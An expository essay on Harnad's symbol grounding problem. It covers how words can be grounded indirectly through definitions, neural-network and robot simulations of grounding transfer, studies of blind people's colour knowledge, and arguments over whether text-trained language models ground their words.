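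Researchers also dispute whether the primes are universal. David Nash and David Wilkins argue that Warlpiri, an Australian language, has no word for "part". Wierzbicka replies that its speakers express the idea with a verb that usually means "have", in sentences like "the body has many things: head, arms, legs". Nash and Wilkins say this verb is about possession, but Wierzbicka objects that a body does not own its arms. She may be right about the verb, but if a prime can be one sense of a word with other meanings, it is hard to say what would count as a language without it.

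A more basic problem for both the primes and the minimal sets is that a reader can know every word in a definition and still not recognise the thing it defines. Bullock's students could recognise "colour" from a definition because they had been seeing colours all their lives. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues accept that nobody can learn what "ochre" refers to without having seen the colour, yet their method counts a word as learned once the reader knows the words in its definition. In the fifteen-word dictionary, "red" is a "dark color", and "apple" and "tomato" are both "red fruit". A reader who had grounded the five necessary words would count as knowing all fifteen, but could not pick out red things or tell an apple from a tomato. The smallest set of words that breaks every circle may therefore be too small to connect all the others to the world.

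## How new words are built from grounded ones

Harnad's theory requires both a chain of dictionary definitions from known words to new ones and what Harnad and Cangelosi call grounding transfer. The links a learner has built between known words and the world must carry over to a new word defined by them, so that the learner can recognise what the new word refers to.

### Recognising a first zebra

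Suppose a learner has one detector for horses and another for stripes. Each gives a number from 0 to 1 for how well something fits. Someone then says that a zebra is a striped horse, and the learner combines the two detectors:

zebra = horse × striped

| What the learner sees | Horse | Striped | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brown horse | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A striped shirt | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
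| A first zebra | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

If the learner says "zebra" whenever the result is above 0.5, it will name the first zebra it meets without any practice on zebras, and it will ignore the horse and the shirt. Definitions can also use "not", so a horse without stripes is horse × (1 − striped).

The formula works only if the detectors also work on combinations of features that were absent from their training. A horse detector trained on plain horses may depend partly on the plain coat, just as a forager may rely on a pale cap because it always comes with a ring. If that detector gives the zebra only 0.4, the result falls to 0.38 and the learner fails to recognise the animal, even though the definition is correct and the learner can already recognise every ordinary horse.

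Small errors also add up when definitions depend on other definitions. Suppose each detector catches 95 per cent of the things it should, and the misses are independent. A word that combines two detectors will catch about 90 per cent, a word that combines two such words will catch 81 per cent, and a word one step further on will catch 66 per cent. A reader could therefore work through a whole dictionary from a few hundred grounded words and still be bad at recognising things defined many steps away from them.

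### Foragers that listened to each other

Harnad and Cangelosi's simulated foragers were an early model of learning from other learners' words. In *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft Over Sensorimotor Toil*, each mushroom has or lacks each of five features. A forager should eat mushrooms with black spots. It should mark the place where it finds one with a dark stalk, because digging there protects it from a toxin. If a mushroom has both features, the forager should also return later, because more of that kind will soon grow there. The other three features don't affect what the forager should do.

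Each forager was a neural network with eight inputs, five internal units and eight outputs. One input gave the direction of the nearest mushroom, five gave its features, and three carried any calls from another forager. The outputs controlled movement, the three actions (eat, mark and return) and a call for each action. After every attempt, the program compared the forager's actions and calls with the correct ones and adjusted the network's connections. In each generation of 100 foragers, the 20 most successful had five offspring each. The offspring inherited their parent's starting connections, with random changes, but nothing the parent had learned.

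For 200 generations, the foragers learned only to eat and mark. After that, their lives included a second stage of 2,000 actions, in which they learned to return. Some learned this from the mushrooms' features. Others received no features and heard only the calls for "eat" and "mark". Ten generations later, the best foragers that learned from calls averaged 54.7 correct returns, compared with 44.1 for the best that learned from features.

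Part of this advantage may come from easier input. The calls gave a forager exactly the information it needed, while a forager that looked at the mushrooms had to ignore three useless features. The program also kept correcting the foragers that heard calls, so they did not learn to return from the calls alone. The number of returns does not show whether they could have recognised the right mushrooms by sight alone.

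Cangelosi and Harnad also measured how far apart the internal units placed the four kinds of mushroom. The table names each kind by what the forager should do with it.

| Kinds compared | Learned from features | Learned from calls |
|---|---|---|
| Return and eat only | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| Return and mark only | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Return and do nothing | 1.52 | 1.61 |
| Eat only and mark only | 1.47 | 1.42 |
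| Eat only and do nothing | 1.02 | 0.93 |
| Mark only and do nothing | 1.02 | 0.95 |

Cangelosi and Harnad's text gives 1.25 instead of 1.61 for one pair, apparently by mistake. Learning from calls moved the "return" mushrooms further from all the others, which they interpret as categorical perception produced by language. But all mushrooms of one kind came with identical calls, so learning from calls also meant learning from cleaner input.

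In *From Sensorimotor Categories and Pantomime to Grounded Symbols and Propositions*, Harnad accepts that combining pairs of categories into new ones in a toy world does not show that the method could scale up to a full language.

### From names back to pictures

A better test is to teach a learner a new word using only other words, then show it the thing itself. Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad (2000) did this with ten neural networks in *From Robotic Toil to Symbolic Theft*. Each network had 49 inputs for a picture and six for names, all feeding the same five internal units. The networks first learned to sort circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles of various sizes, and then to name them. In the last stage they received only pairs of names, such as "circle" with "symmetric" and "ellipse" with "asymmetric", and learned to reproduce both.

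The researchers then showed the networks the pictures again. A picture of a circle could produce the word "symmetric" only if it affected the internal units in much the same way as the word "circle" had. Control networks had learned to sort the shapes but had skipped the stage that taught the four simple names.

Cangelosi and colleagues repeated the experiment with animals. The networks learned "horse", "turtle", "stripes" and "spots" from pictures, then learned from names alone that a horse with stripes was a "zebra" and a turtle with spots was a "sportoise". The table shows how often the networks gave the right new name to a picture. The animal figures are averages across individual networks.

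| New word | Had learned the simple names | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| "Symmetric" or "asymmetric" | 92% | 63% |
| "Zebra" | 78% | 61% |
| "Sportoise" | 90% | 10% |

The control networks named 61 per cent of the zebras correctly, although the paper's text says that they named only 7 per cent of the animals correctly. The zebra score may not count against grounding transfer, because nine of these ten networks did not name a single sportoise correctly, which suggests that most of them tended to call everything a zebra. None of them named at least half of both animals correctly, while eight of the ten networks that knew the simple names did. Similarly, five of the control networks in the first experiment got every circle and square right and every ellipse and rectangle wrong, as if they called all shapes symmetric.

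These results are good evidence that grounding can transfer in a small network. The animal experiment provides stronger evidence than the shape experiment, because sorting the shapes had already taught the networks something about symmetry. Before the networks learned any names, their internal units placed circles closer to squares than to ellipses or rectangles, and three of the ten control networks correctly applied "symmetric" and "asymmetric" anyway. In both experiments, the networks also needed many repetitions with correction to learn the new names, whereas a person may need to hear "a zebra is a striped horse" only once.

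### Building "carry" from "grab"

A definition of an action should let the learner perform it. Cangelosi and Riga (2006), in *An Embodied Model for Sensorimotor Grounding and Grounding Transfer*, tested this with a simulated robot that had two arms and four wheels. The robot first imitated another robot to learn eight basic actions and their names, including closing the left arm, closing the right arm and moving forward. A person then typed definitions in which "grab" meant closing the left arm and closing the right arm, and "carry" meant grabbing and moving forward.

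To learn "grab", the robot's network took "close left arm" as input and recorded the forces it would have sent to the joints, without moving the robot. It then took "grab" as input and adjusted its connections to bring its output closer to those forces. It did the same for the right arm. The robot produced its own training data from words it already knew, so nobody had to demonstrate grabbing.

The robot learned five actions defined using basic ones. It also learned three more, including "carry" and "pull", defined using those five. In all ten runs, it ended these actions in almost the right posture. The average error was 0.05 for the five actions, 0.09 for the three, and 0.08 for the basic ones. Its path to the final posture was less accurate, especially for the three actions defined using the five.

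This goes further than the zebra experiment because "carry" depends on "grab", which the robot had also learned by definition. But both words combine movements of different joints, which can happen at the same time without interfering. Many verbs also require actions in the right order, such as "lift" and then "tilt" to pour from a jug. Because the network's only inputs were words, the robot learned to grab on command but could not recognise grabbing by sight or tell whether there was anything between its arms.

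### Telling people the rule

People can use a definition only if they can judge the features in it and combine them as it requires. Rosedahl, Serota and Ashby (2021), in *When instructions don't help*, had 58 students sort 600 striped discs into two categories. Some students had rule-based categories, and others had information-integration categories, which require weighing the stripes' thickness and tilt against each other. About half the students in each condition heard the best strategy at the start and saw a reminder after every mistake. The table shows accuracy on the last 50 discs.

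| Category | Strategy described | With the description | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | A if the lines are thick and tilted | 82% | 65% |
| Information-integration | A if the lines are more thick than tilted | 80% | 80% |

By the end, 13 of the 14 students who had heard the rule were using a rule of the right type, compared with three of the 13 who had not heard it. Describing the information-integration strategy made no detectable difference to the students' accuracy, how fast they learned or how they sorted the discs.

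Both descriptions were accurate. A robot that could measure thickness and tilt and convert them to a common scale could follow the second one perfectly. People have no such scale, so they find it hard to say whether a disc is more thick than tilted. The rule-based description lets them judge each feature separately and join the two answers with "and", as in the formula for a zebra.

Rosedahl and colleagues take this as support for COVIS, in which the procedural system cannot use verbal rules. But they tested only one sentence for the information-integration categories, and a clearer sentence, or one with worked examples, might have helped. The groups were also small, with 13 to 16 people each, because the pandemic stopped the study before it reached the planned 104 participants.

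Even a good description left the students with something to learn. Those who heard "thick and tilted" still improved over the first 300 discs, because they had not been told how thick or how tilted. Rosedahl and colleagues think training in radiology may work similarly. A novice can learn at once that five or more specks of calcium in a cubic centimetre of breast tissue call for further tests, but needs practice to judge whether the specks have unusual shapes.

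Learning a category from words may have some of the same effects as learning it by trial and error. Harnad describes an experiment in which people who learned a category by trial and error showed a late positive brain response, while those who failed to learn it did not. When the researchers told the second group which feature mattered, that group began to sort correctly and showed the response too. The response may simply reflect applying a rule, however the person learned it.

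### Describing and showing

Teachers can also teach a category by showing examples. Research on category learning has mostly left out teaching by words, according to *Sharing visual teaching categories through language* (2023), but a few studies have compared words with examples. Moskvichev, Tikhonov and Steyvers propose in *A Picture is Worth 7.17 Words* (2019) that words are best for setting a category's rough limits and examples are best for fine adjustments. A teacher can say "ignore the size", but might need many examples to show that size doesn't matter. A pair of pictures will probably work better than a paragraph for showing exactly how thick a thick line is.

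Simulated teachers show a similar trade-off. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023), language and well-chosen examples worked about equally well when the teacher could send very little information, but language did better once messages could be longer.

Harnad's requirement that speaker and hearer share the relevant categories also matters in practice. *Show or Tell?* (2020) reports on a game in which people collected objects worth different numbers of points. Some teachers played while a learner watched, and others sent messages such as "pink is high positive, turquoise circle is low positive". When teacher and learner did not see the same things, colour words fell from 13.0 to 1.7 per cent of the words in messages, and shape words almost disappeared. Teachers instead referred to relations between objects and to specific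 numbers. Demonstrations lost less of their effectiveness than explanations did, presumably because a teacher can demonstrate without naming any features.

Long definitions are hard to use because people have to keep them in mind. *Within-category discontinuity interacts with verbal rule complexity in perceptual category learning* (2007) reports that more complex verbal rules made rule-based categories harder to learn but did not affect the learning of information-integration categories. Trying to define everything from a very small set of words, as Bullock did with semantic primes, may therefore produce definitions that are correct but too long to use easily.

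Children can learn words that combine ideas they already have. Lorusso, Pigazzini and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of the Visual Versus Verbal Modality in Learning Novel Verbs*, taught 100 Italian children aged six to ten invented verbs such as "gingere", which meant doing a good deed for an elderly person. For each verb, the children either saw six drawings or heard six descriptions of the same scenes. A voice told them whether the person in each scene was doing the action. For example, a boy helping his grandmother set the table was an example of "gingere", but the boy helping another boy was not.

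Children of all ages explained the verbs better after hearing descriptions. But when 15 children in a second experiment decided which pictures showed the action, they were slower and no more accurate for verbs learned from descriptions. Explaining a word and recognising its referents are different skills, and Harnad's definition of grounding depends on recognition. However, nobody gave the children a definition. They had to work out what the scenes had in common, so the study compares two ways of presenting labelled examples.

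### What words known only from language evoke

If grounding transfers, a new word might evoke some of the same bodily responses as the words that define it. People who see a word such as "cloud" tend to start an upward hand movement faster than a downward one, and "basement" has the opposite effect. This happens even when they are responding only to the colour of the letters.

In *Immediate sensorimotor grounding of novel concepts learned from language alone*, Günther, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) taught people new words with definitions such as "mende = bionic foot" or "mende = enhanced head". People then read sentences such as "You scratch your mende" and moved a hand up or down to say whether they made sense. They responded faster when the movement matched the position of the body part. The sound of "mende" doesn't suggest up or down, so the effect must have come from the definition.

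The effect seems to depend on people having to think about a word's meaning. In *The limits of automatic sensorimotor processing during word processing* (Günther, Press and colleagues, 2021), people read stories that introduced new words for things such as an artificial sun or an underground city. They read the stories again after a night's sleep and then responded to the colour of the words. Most could say whether each thing was high or low, but they were not reliably faster at moving their hands in the matching direction. The result was the same in a second experiment, which added another evening of reading and questions that people had to answer correctly.

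People might have needed more time to absorb the new words, so Günther and colleagues also tested familiar words for things that people had rarely or never experienced directly, including "Pegasus", "Jupiter" and "goldmine". Two experiments with such words found no reliable effect. The researchers estimated that the results of the four experiments were between 20 and 97 times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one. A small effect is still possible, because all four differences were slightly in the predicted direction and the one in the second experiment was close to statistical significance.

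In an earlier experiment by Birte Öttl and colleagues, people learned new words while seeing the objects in a high or low position, and the automatic effect did appear. Direct and indirect grounding may therefore differ in strength. This does not count against Harnad's theory, which requires a person to be able to pick out what a word refers to but does not require an automatic movement in its direction. A person who can say that an underground city is low has already learned something useful from the definition.

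Günther has also worked on how people might imagine things that they know only from language. Günther, Petilli and colleagues (2020), in *Images of the unseen*, present a model that starts with words for things people have seen. From these, it learns how a word's pattern of use in texts corresponds to the appearance of what it names:

predicted appearance = learned mapping × pattern of use in texts

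The model can then predict an appearance for a word using only information about how the word is used. When people chose which of two images better represented such a word, they picked the one the model predicted more often than expected by chance.

In *Indirect experiential grounding*, Ulrich, Harpaintner and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar mapping in the brain. They scanned 51 psychology students and graduates reading abstract psychology terms, such as "flashback" and "melancholy". Terms that occur in similar contexts in texts tended to produce similar patterns of brain activity, mostly in visual areas but also in some areas that were active when people squeezed a ball.

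The study shows that such a mapping could exist, but not that people learned these words through it. They could have learned a word like "melancholy" from feeling it themselves, and the researchers deliberately chose terms for which graduates in a pilot study reported more concrete experience than students did. The scans also can't show whether the activity helped people understand the words. Ulrich and colleagues say that only a study with new words could test whether people extend the mapping to things they have never experienced.

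### Where definitions fall short

A definition combines detectors that a learner already has, so it cannot supply a detector the learner lacks. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* gives the example of taramasalata, a Greek dip. The word occurs in the same sorts of sentences as "tasty", so a reader who has never eaten the dip can infer that it probably tastes good. If the reader also learns that it contains fish roe and lemon, they might recognise it on first trying it, but only if they have already tasted those ingredients or something like them.

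Colour words show the same limit. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* is about words such as "blue" and "meow" in the early speech of children born blind or deaf. A blind child can learn to say "blue" and can learn that it is a colour and that people use it to describe the sky. No definition will let the child sort blue cups from red ones by sight. The word is well connected to the child's other words, and through them to things the child can touch and hear, but it lacks the direct link to the seen colour that it has for a sighted child.

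Other definitions fail because their parts can't be combined by multiplication. A toy horse is not a horse, so a good horse detector should give it a low number, and multiplying by "toy" can only lower it. To understand the phrase, a learner has to know that a toy horse has the shape of a horse but lacks most of its other features. The same reasoning applies to "stone lion" and "fake mushroom".

In 1981, the psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith pointed out that a guppy is a better example of a pet fish than it is of a pet or of a fish. Multiplying scores between 0 and 1 can't produce this result, because the product never exceeds the lower score. If a guppy scores 0.4 as a pet and 0.6 as a fish, the product is 0.24, but its score as a pet fish should be above 0.6. Harnad could answer that these scores measure how typical something is, whereas his theory concerns whether it belongs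 to the category. A guppy is a pet and a fish, so it is a pet fish. This answer fails for toy horses, because a toy horse is not a horse.

A definition may also have to specify how parts fit together. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Categorization* retells an ancient Buddhist dialogue in which the monk Nagasena asks a king what makes his chariot a chariot. The wheels, yoke and chassis make a chariot only when they are assembled and working together. A learner with detectors for each part would therefore also need grounded words such as "on", "under" and "pull", and would need to combine them in the right order. Nagasena concludes that categories depend on convention and use and have no fixed definition. If he is right, even a long definition will leave out some cases, although it may still be good enough for most conversations.

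Abstract words are the hardest test, because their definitions tend to contain other abstract words. Cangelosi and Harnad write that perceptual categories support a network of words that leads from "horse" and "striped" up to "goodness", "truth" and "beauty". Their simulations went only as far as "zebra" and "return", and no experiment has traced an abstract word through its definitions back to things a learner has seen or done.

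The students in Corral and Carpenter's study came closest to learning an abstract category from words, but they still misjudged about a third of new cases even when given both explanations and examples of true experiments.

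## Whether text alone can replace grounded categories

Adults born blind have learned colour words only from what other people say and write, but they have learned thousands of other words with the help of touch, hearing and movement. A language model trained only on text has learned every word from other words. In Harnad's theory, a blind adult can ground "red" indirectly, through words that already connect to things the person has felt or heard, while the model has no such words to start from.

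### What people born blind know about colour

*Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes experiments by Judy Kim and colleagues with 20 adults born blind and 19 sighted adults. When asked the usual colour of a banana, only half the blind adults said yellow, compared with nearly all the sighted adults. But the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both expected two strawberries or two stop signs to share a colour, and both were less sure about two books. They also made similar predictions about unfamiliar objects, such as a green gem used for power on an imaginary island.

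Blind people therefore did worse on a simple fact than on the reasoning behind it. In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), Marina Bedny, the senior researcher, says that a common intuition since Locke has instead been that blind people could learn isolated facts about colour but not understand it in depth.

Ordinary writing contains a lot of this knowledge, though seldom as plain statements. In *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, van Paridon and Lupyan started with ratings of nine colours by 12 blind and 20 sighted New Zealanders on 17 scales, such as cold to hot, and added ratings from 130 sighted American students. Blind and sighted people's ratings were very similar, though blind people agreed with one another somewhat less than sighted people did.

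The researchers then trained a simple model on fiction. It gave each word a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts got similar lists. To place blue on the scale from cold to hot, they calculated:

score = cosine of the angle between (hot − cold) and blue

The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose each list had only two numbers, with "hot" at (3, 1), "cold" at (1, 3) and "blue" at (1, 4). Then hot − cold is (2, −2), and its cosine with "blue" is −0.51, which puts "blue" on the cold side. Cosines from the real model predicted the ratings of both blind and sighted people.

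Van Paridon and Lupyan next removed sentences from the fiction to see which ones had mattered. Removing those that contained both a colour and a word from the scale, such as "his lips were blue with cold", made no measurable difference to the predictions. The predictions got much worse when they removed sentences containing any of 242 linking words, such as "ice" for blue and cold or "banana" for yellow and ripe. The loss of text alone doesn't explain this, because removing these sentences cut the text by 31 per cent, and another test that cut it by 80 per cent worsened the predictions less.

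A blind person knows ice by touch. If they come to associate "blue" with cold because both words occur near "ice", the association connects "blue" to something they have felt, much as "zebra" is connected to horses and stripes. A model trained on fiction can connect "blue" only to other words, including "ice".

Verbs for seeing and for light give similar results. *There’s more to “sparkle” than meets the eye* (Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues, 2019) compared what these verbs mean to 25 blind and 22 sighted people. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* (Hauptman, Elli and colleagues, 2024) reports that blind adults, like sighted people, distinguish "flash" from "glow" by the light's intensity and whether it comes and goes.

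Hauptman and colleagues asked blind and sighted adults to rate how similar pairs of words were in meaning. The groups agreed least about birds and mammals, and more about words like "sparkle". Blind people also agreed less with one another about birds than sighted people did (average correlation 0.19 versus 0.44). People can explain "sparkle" in a sentence, but they rarely mention the many small visible differences between a crow and a seagull. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* cites a similar earlier finding, in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows.

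Blind people may also connect "see" to their own ways of exploring things. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* (Dutriaux and Bottini, 2025) reports an experiment in which 25 people who had been blind since birth or early childhood and 25 sighted people memorised phrases such as "to take a guitar" and "to see a guitar", with their hands either on the table or behind their backs. Both groups remembered "take" phrases less well with their hands behind their backs. Posture affected memory for "see" phrases only in blind people, which suggests that the verb involves their hands. But they remembered these phrases better with their hands behind their backs, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, so it isn't clear what the hands contribute.

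### What text-trained models know about the senses

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes looking for measurable differences between the concepts of grounded and ungrounded systems. If there are none, there is little reason to claim that grounding matters. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences by having four models rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales, with the same instructions that thousands of human raters had received. Six scales asked about the senses, five asked about actions with parts of the body, and seven did not ask directly about the senses or the body.

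For each model and scale, the researchers checked whether the model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other. The table shows how many comparisons gave no evidence that the model did worse.

| Kind of scale | Example | GPT-4 | All four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | How exciting or calming a flower is | 7 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | How much people experience a flower by smell | 4 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
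| Motor | How much people experience a flower by moving the torso | 2 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

The other models were GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini. GPT-4 and Gemini, which had learned from images as well as text, matched people better on scales related to vision. This fits the idea that images supply something text lacks, but GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways. All four models are now several generations old, so the table is weak evidence of how current ones would score.

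Text may already contain some of the missing knowledge. Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, trained a small network to predict human sensorimotor ratings from lists of numbers that older models had learned from text. On words the network had not seen, its average squared error was about 0.016, compared with 0.028 for always guessing the average rating. Errors were lowest for taste and smell, but those ratings are easy to predict because most words score near zero on both.

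A model can also improve a great deal without any new senses. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) further trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of 2,358 English words. They then used a separate set of words to compare the model's distances between words with people's. A score of 1 would mean that both ranked the distances identically. The training raised the score from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.58, so the model had learned more than a list of English answers. Training on sensory knowledge in a question-and-answer format helped far less.

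The model may already have had most of the information and needed to learn how people use the rating scales. Or the ratings may have given it new information from people who had smelled flowers and kicked balls. These explanations are hard to separate. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, raise the related difficulty that nobody knows how much sensory experience language already contains.

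A model's score, whether high or low, doesn't settle whether its words are grounded. A rating of how strongly people experience flowers by smell is a fact about people, and a model could get every such fact right without being able to tell a rose from petrol by smell. A person who can easily smell the difference might still give unusual ratings.

### Linking two vocabularies

A more direct test is whether a model connects words to what is around a speaker. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on transcripts of conversations with children. The transcripts include notes on what was happening, such as a child taking a book. They gave every word two unrelated code numbers, one for the notes and one for speech, so the model had to learn that "book" in a note was connected to "book" in speech.

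They tested 100 common nouns. For each one, they compared how well the model predicted the spoken word after a note that mentioned the same thing and after notes that mentioned something else:

gain = log(probability after a matching note / probability after a non-matching note)

If a model gave the spoken word "book" a probability of 0.20 after a note about a book and 0.02 after a note about a toy, the ratio would be 10 and the gain would be 2.3, using natural logarithms. A gain of 0 would mean the note made no difference.

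The models learned the connection, and how often the words occurred together could not fully explain it. Most of the relevant processing happened in the middle layers, where some components carried information from the note to the point where the model predicted the next word. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned to do this, as did another recent type. An older type, which has to compress everything it has read into a single running summary, did not.

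These experiments show how a network can link two sets of symbols, but in the main version both sets are words. Somebody who could already recognise a book saw the child take it and wrote "book" in the notes, so the hardest part of Harnad's problem had been solved before training began. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced the notes with photographs, using a vision network that had never received text. That version comes much closer to connecting a word with what it refers to. But like the network trained on one child's recordings, it still relies on exposure alone, without doing anything with the objects that the words name.

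### When models also learn from images and reward

Few leading models now learn only from text, which changes the debate over whether text alone can replace grounded categories. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that chatbots increasingly handle images and use tools, and that further training after text prediction has become central to their abilities.

Models trained on images can now often recognise zebras and many other visible things in photographs. They therefore have at least part of the ability that Harnad's definition of grounding requires, which is to pick out what their words refer to. But they usually learn this from pictures that people have captioned, and a photograph does not show how heavy a box is or whether a lid will turn.

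The second change is that developers reward models for their own attempts. A model writes an answer, receives a score and becomes more or less likely to write similar answers, much as the reward-only rule changed the forager's weights after a meal. The score often reflects what people prefer, but a model can also write a program and run it, and whether the program crashes doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Such a model could learn the category "program that crashes" by trial and error, as the forager learned about toadstools. A model can learn this way only about things it can act on, which for most chatbots are text, programs and websites.

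Coelho Mollo and Millière give Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series as examples of robot models whose training connects perception, action and success in dealing with physical objects. But tests of π0.5 showed that a robot can learn to act successfully and still attach a name to a place instead of an object.

### Harnad's robot test

Alan Turing proposed that a machine should count as thinking if people could not tell its written conversation from a person's. In *Language writ large*, Harnad calls this test T2. His T3 test also requires the machine to be able to do what people can do with the things its words refer to, with abilities indistinguishable from a person's. He thinks only a robot that passes T3 would be grounded.

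He prefers T3 because of an argument by Searle, who imagined following a program by hand without understanding the language. Searle could not become a T3 robot this way, because seeing a mushroom and picking it up require more than following a program. The argument therefore doesn't apply to T3, although this doesn't prove that a T3 robot would understand anything.

In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad says that language models do well at T2 by cheating with "a superhuman database of crib notes" written by people who learned their categories directly. He argues that the models cannot even ground a word indirectly, through its definition, because they have not grounded any of the words in that definition.

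He concedes, however, that the words in a definition need to be grounded for the learner but not for whoever supplies the definition. People can learn from a dictionary even though it understands nothing. Someone who learns from a language model that a zebra is a striped horse will recognise the first zebra they meet as easily as if a zookeeper had told them, and a T3 robot could learn from the model in the same way. An ungrounded source does have one practical weakness, which is that it can't find a mistake in its description of a toadstool by looking at a toadstool.

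The concession means that people could use models to pass on most of a language's vocabulary even if Harnad is right about the models. His theory requires only that the learner already have a base of grounded words, perhaps 1,000 by his estimate.

T3 is also much more demanding than his account of how a single word becomes grounded. A forager grounds "toadstool" by learning to recognise toadstools and avoid them, whatever else it can do. A robot that learned only this would fail T3 badly, so by that test its word would not be grounded, even though it had done exactly what the forager did. T3 therefore makes more sense as a test of whether researchers have explained human abilities as a whole than as a test of whether a particular word is grounded.

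### Getting around the problem

Luciano Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé agree with Harnad that language models lack grounding, but say the models circumvent the problem. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* compares two routes from a question to a claim about the world. On the human route, a person consults and interprets texts, and both that person and the people who wrote the texts have direct experience of the world. On the model's route, a person turns the question into a prompt, the model produces a string of symbols, and a person reads the string as a claim. No step in this route involves experience of the world.

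Floridi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which people ground words: they perceive and handle things, reliable causal chains connect their words to the world, and they belong to a community in which others can ask them to justify what they say. Someone who claims that snow is white may have seen snow, and must answer for the claim if it is wrong. A language model finds patterns in what such people have written. It learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France", which, according to Floridi and colleagues, is different from learning that Paris is the capital of France.

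Their measure of success makes the dependence on human writing explicit. For a person in situation h, the model is reliable if:

claims from the model in situation h ⊆ claims a well-informed person could draw from reliable texts in situation h

The symbol ⊆ means that every claim on the left also appears on the right. This test measures agreement with the texts, not with the world. A model that repeats an error in the texts passes. The customer-service chatbot of Klarna, a payments company, fails if it correctly answers a programming question, because nothing in the company's help pages supports the answer.

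The formal framework clearly describes the difference between the two routes but doesn't prove that the difference matters. Floridi and colleagues leave the arrow for experience out of the model's route because they hold that models have no access to the world. Someone who thought text gives models indirect access would draw the diagram differently.

People also depend on other people's words. Most people who know that Paris is the capital of France have never checked, and nobody alive has seen ancient Rome. Floridi and colleagues reply that human testimony leads back, through a community, to people who had direct contact with the thing described. But a model's training text leads back to the same people. Floridi and colleagues therefore need another point to explain why the words have meaning for a reader and not for a model. They could use Harnad's point that the reader has already grounded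 many of the words, or their own point that the reader is answerable for using them.

They accept that a system could solve part of the problem by forming its own connections to the world, for example with a camera or by moving about. But they object that such systems only process digital versions of sensor data. This is their least convincing argument. Eyes also turn light into signals, and a brain never receives anything else, so it is hard to see why relying on signals would disqualify a robot but not a person.

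### Information with a history

Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a different conclusion because they ask only how a system's internal state could refer to a thing in the world. They require the state to carry information about the thing, though the chain of causes between them can be long and indirect. They also require that evolution, learning or training selected the state because carrying that information helped the system.

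A forager's toadstool detector meets both conditions. It responds to toadstools, and it has its present form because earlier versions led to stomach aches. Harnad's trial-and-error learning is therefore one kind of selection history. The dispute is over whether training on text can provide another.

Text carries information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that further training can meet the second condition. When developers train a chatbot to give accurate answers, success depends on how things are in the world, so training favours internal states that carry information about it. They argue more cautiously that predicting text may sometimes be enough on its own. Networks trained only to predict legal moves in a board game develop internal states that track the pieces, and these states affect which moves they predict.

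On this account, a model needs neither a camera nor a body to refer to things, and having either one isn't enough. A model that receives images may have learned only about patterns of pixels. A language model that sends commands to a separate robot controller doesn't gain a new ability to refer just because the robot moves.

The argument depends on what the training selects for. Imagine that every book wrongly calls a certain mushroom edible. A model trained to predict text will repeat the mistake, and so will a model trained for accuracy if the people checking its answers rely on the same books. A forager that eats the mushroom gets sick and learns otherwise. A model's internal states can carry the same information as the forager's when texts and graders are right, but when both are wrong, the model's training favours what people believe about mushrooms over the truth. This doesn't refute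 Coelho Mollo and Millière, since a state that represents something can sometimes misrepresent it, but it shows that learning from consequences can correct errors that texts and graders share.

Commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's article, Wolfgang Stegemann objects that a thermometer's reading follows the temperature without the thermometer understanding anything. Wojciech Kryszak adds that engineers also adjust simple automatic controllers until each controller's internal states guide it successfully, which seems to satisfy the second condition too. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept both examples, because they say explicitly that a system without a mind or any understanding of language can still have states that represent things. But their kind of grounding is then much easier to achieve than the kind Harnad was looking for.

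They also suggest that a model's internal categories may not match ours. Even the mushroom learners differed over rings and pale caps, and a model trained on billions of pages has far more opportunity to rely on features no person would use.

### Meaning supplied by a teacher

In 2005, Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo reviewed eight proposed solutions to the symbol grounding problem, including Harnad's, and rejected them all. Their "zero semantical commitment condition" required that a system start with no built-in meanings and receive none from anyone who already has them. The system may start with abilities such as perceiving and computing, but it must produce the meanings itself.

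Feedback from a knowledgeable teacher seems to break this rule. The learner finds the useful features without help, but the teacher has decided where the category ends, and the learner will pick up any mistakes the teacher makes. The same is true of DeepMind's agents and of chatbots that people reward for good answers.

Children would also fail to meet the rule, because adults who already know the words correct them when they call a cow a dog. Nobody concludes that children's words are meaningless, so the rule isn't a fair test of whether a particular learner's words mean anything. It is more useful as a requirement for explanations of how the first learners acquired their categories.

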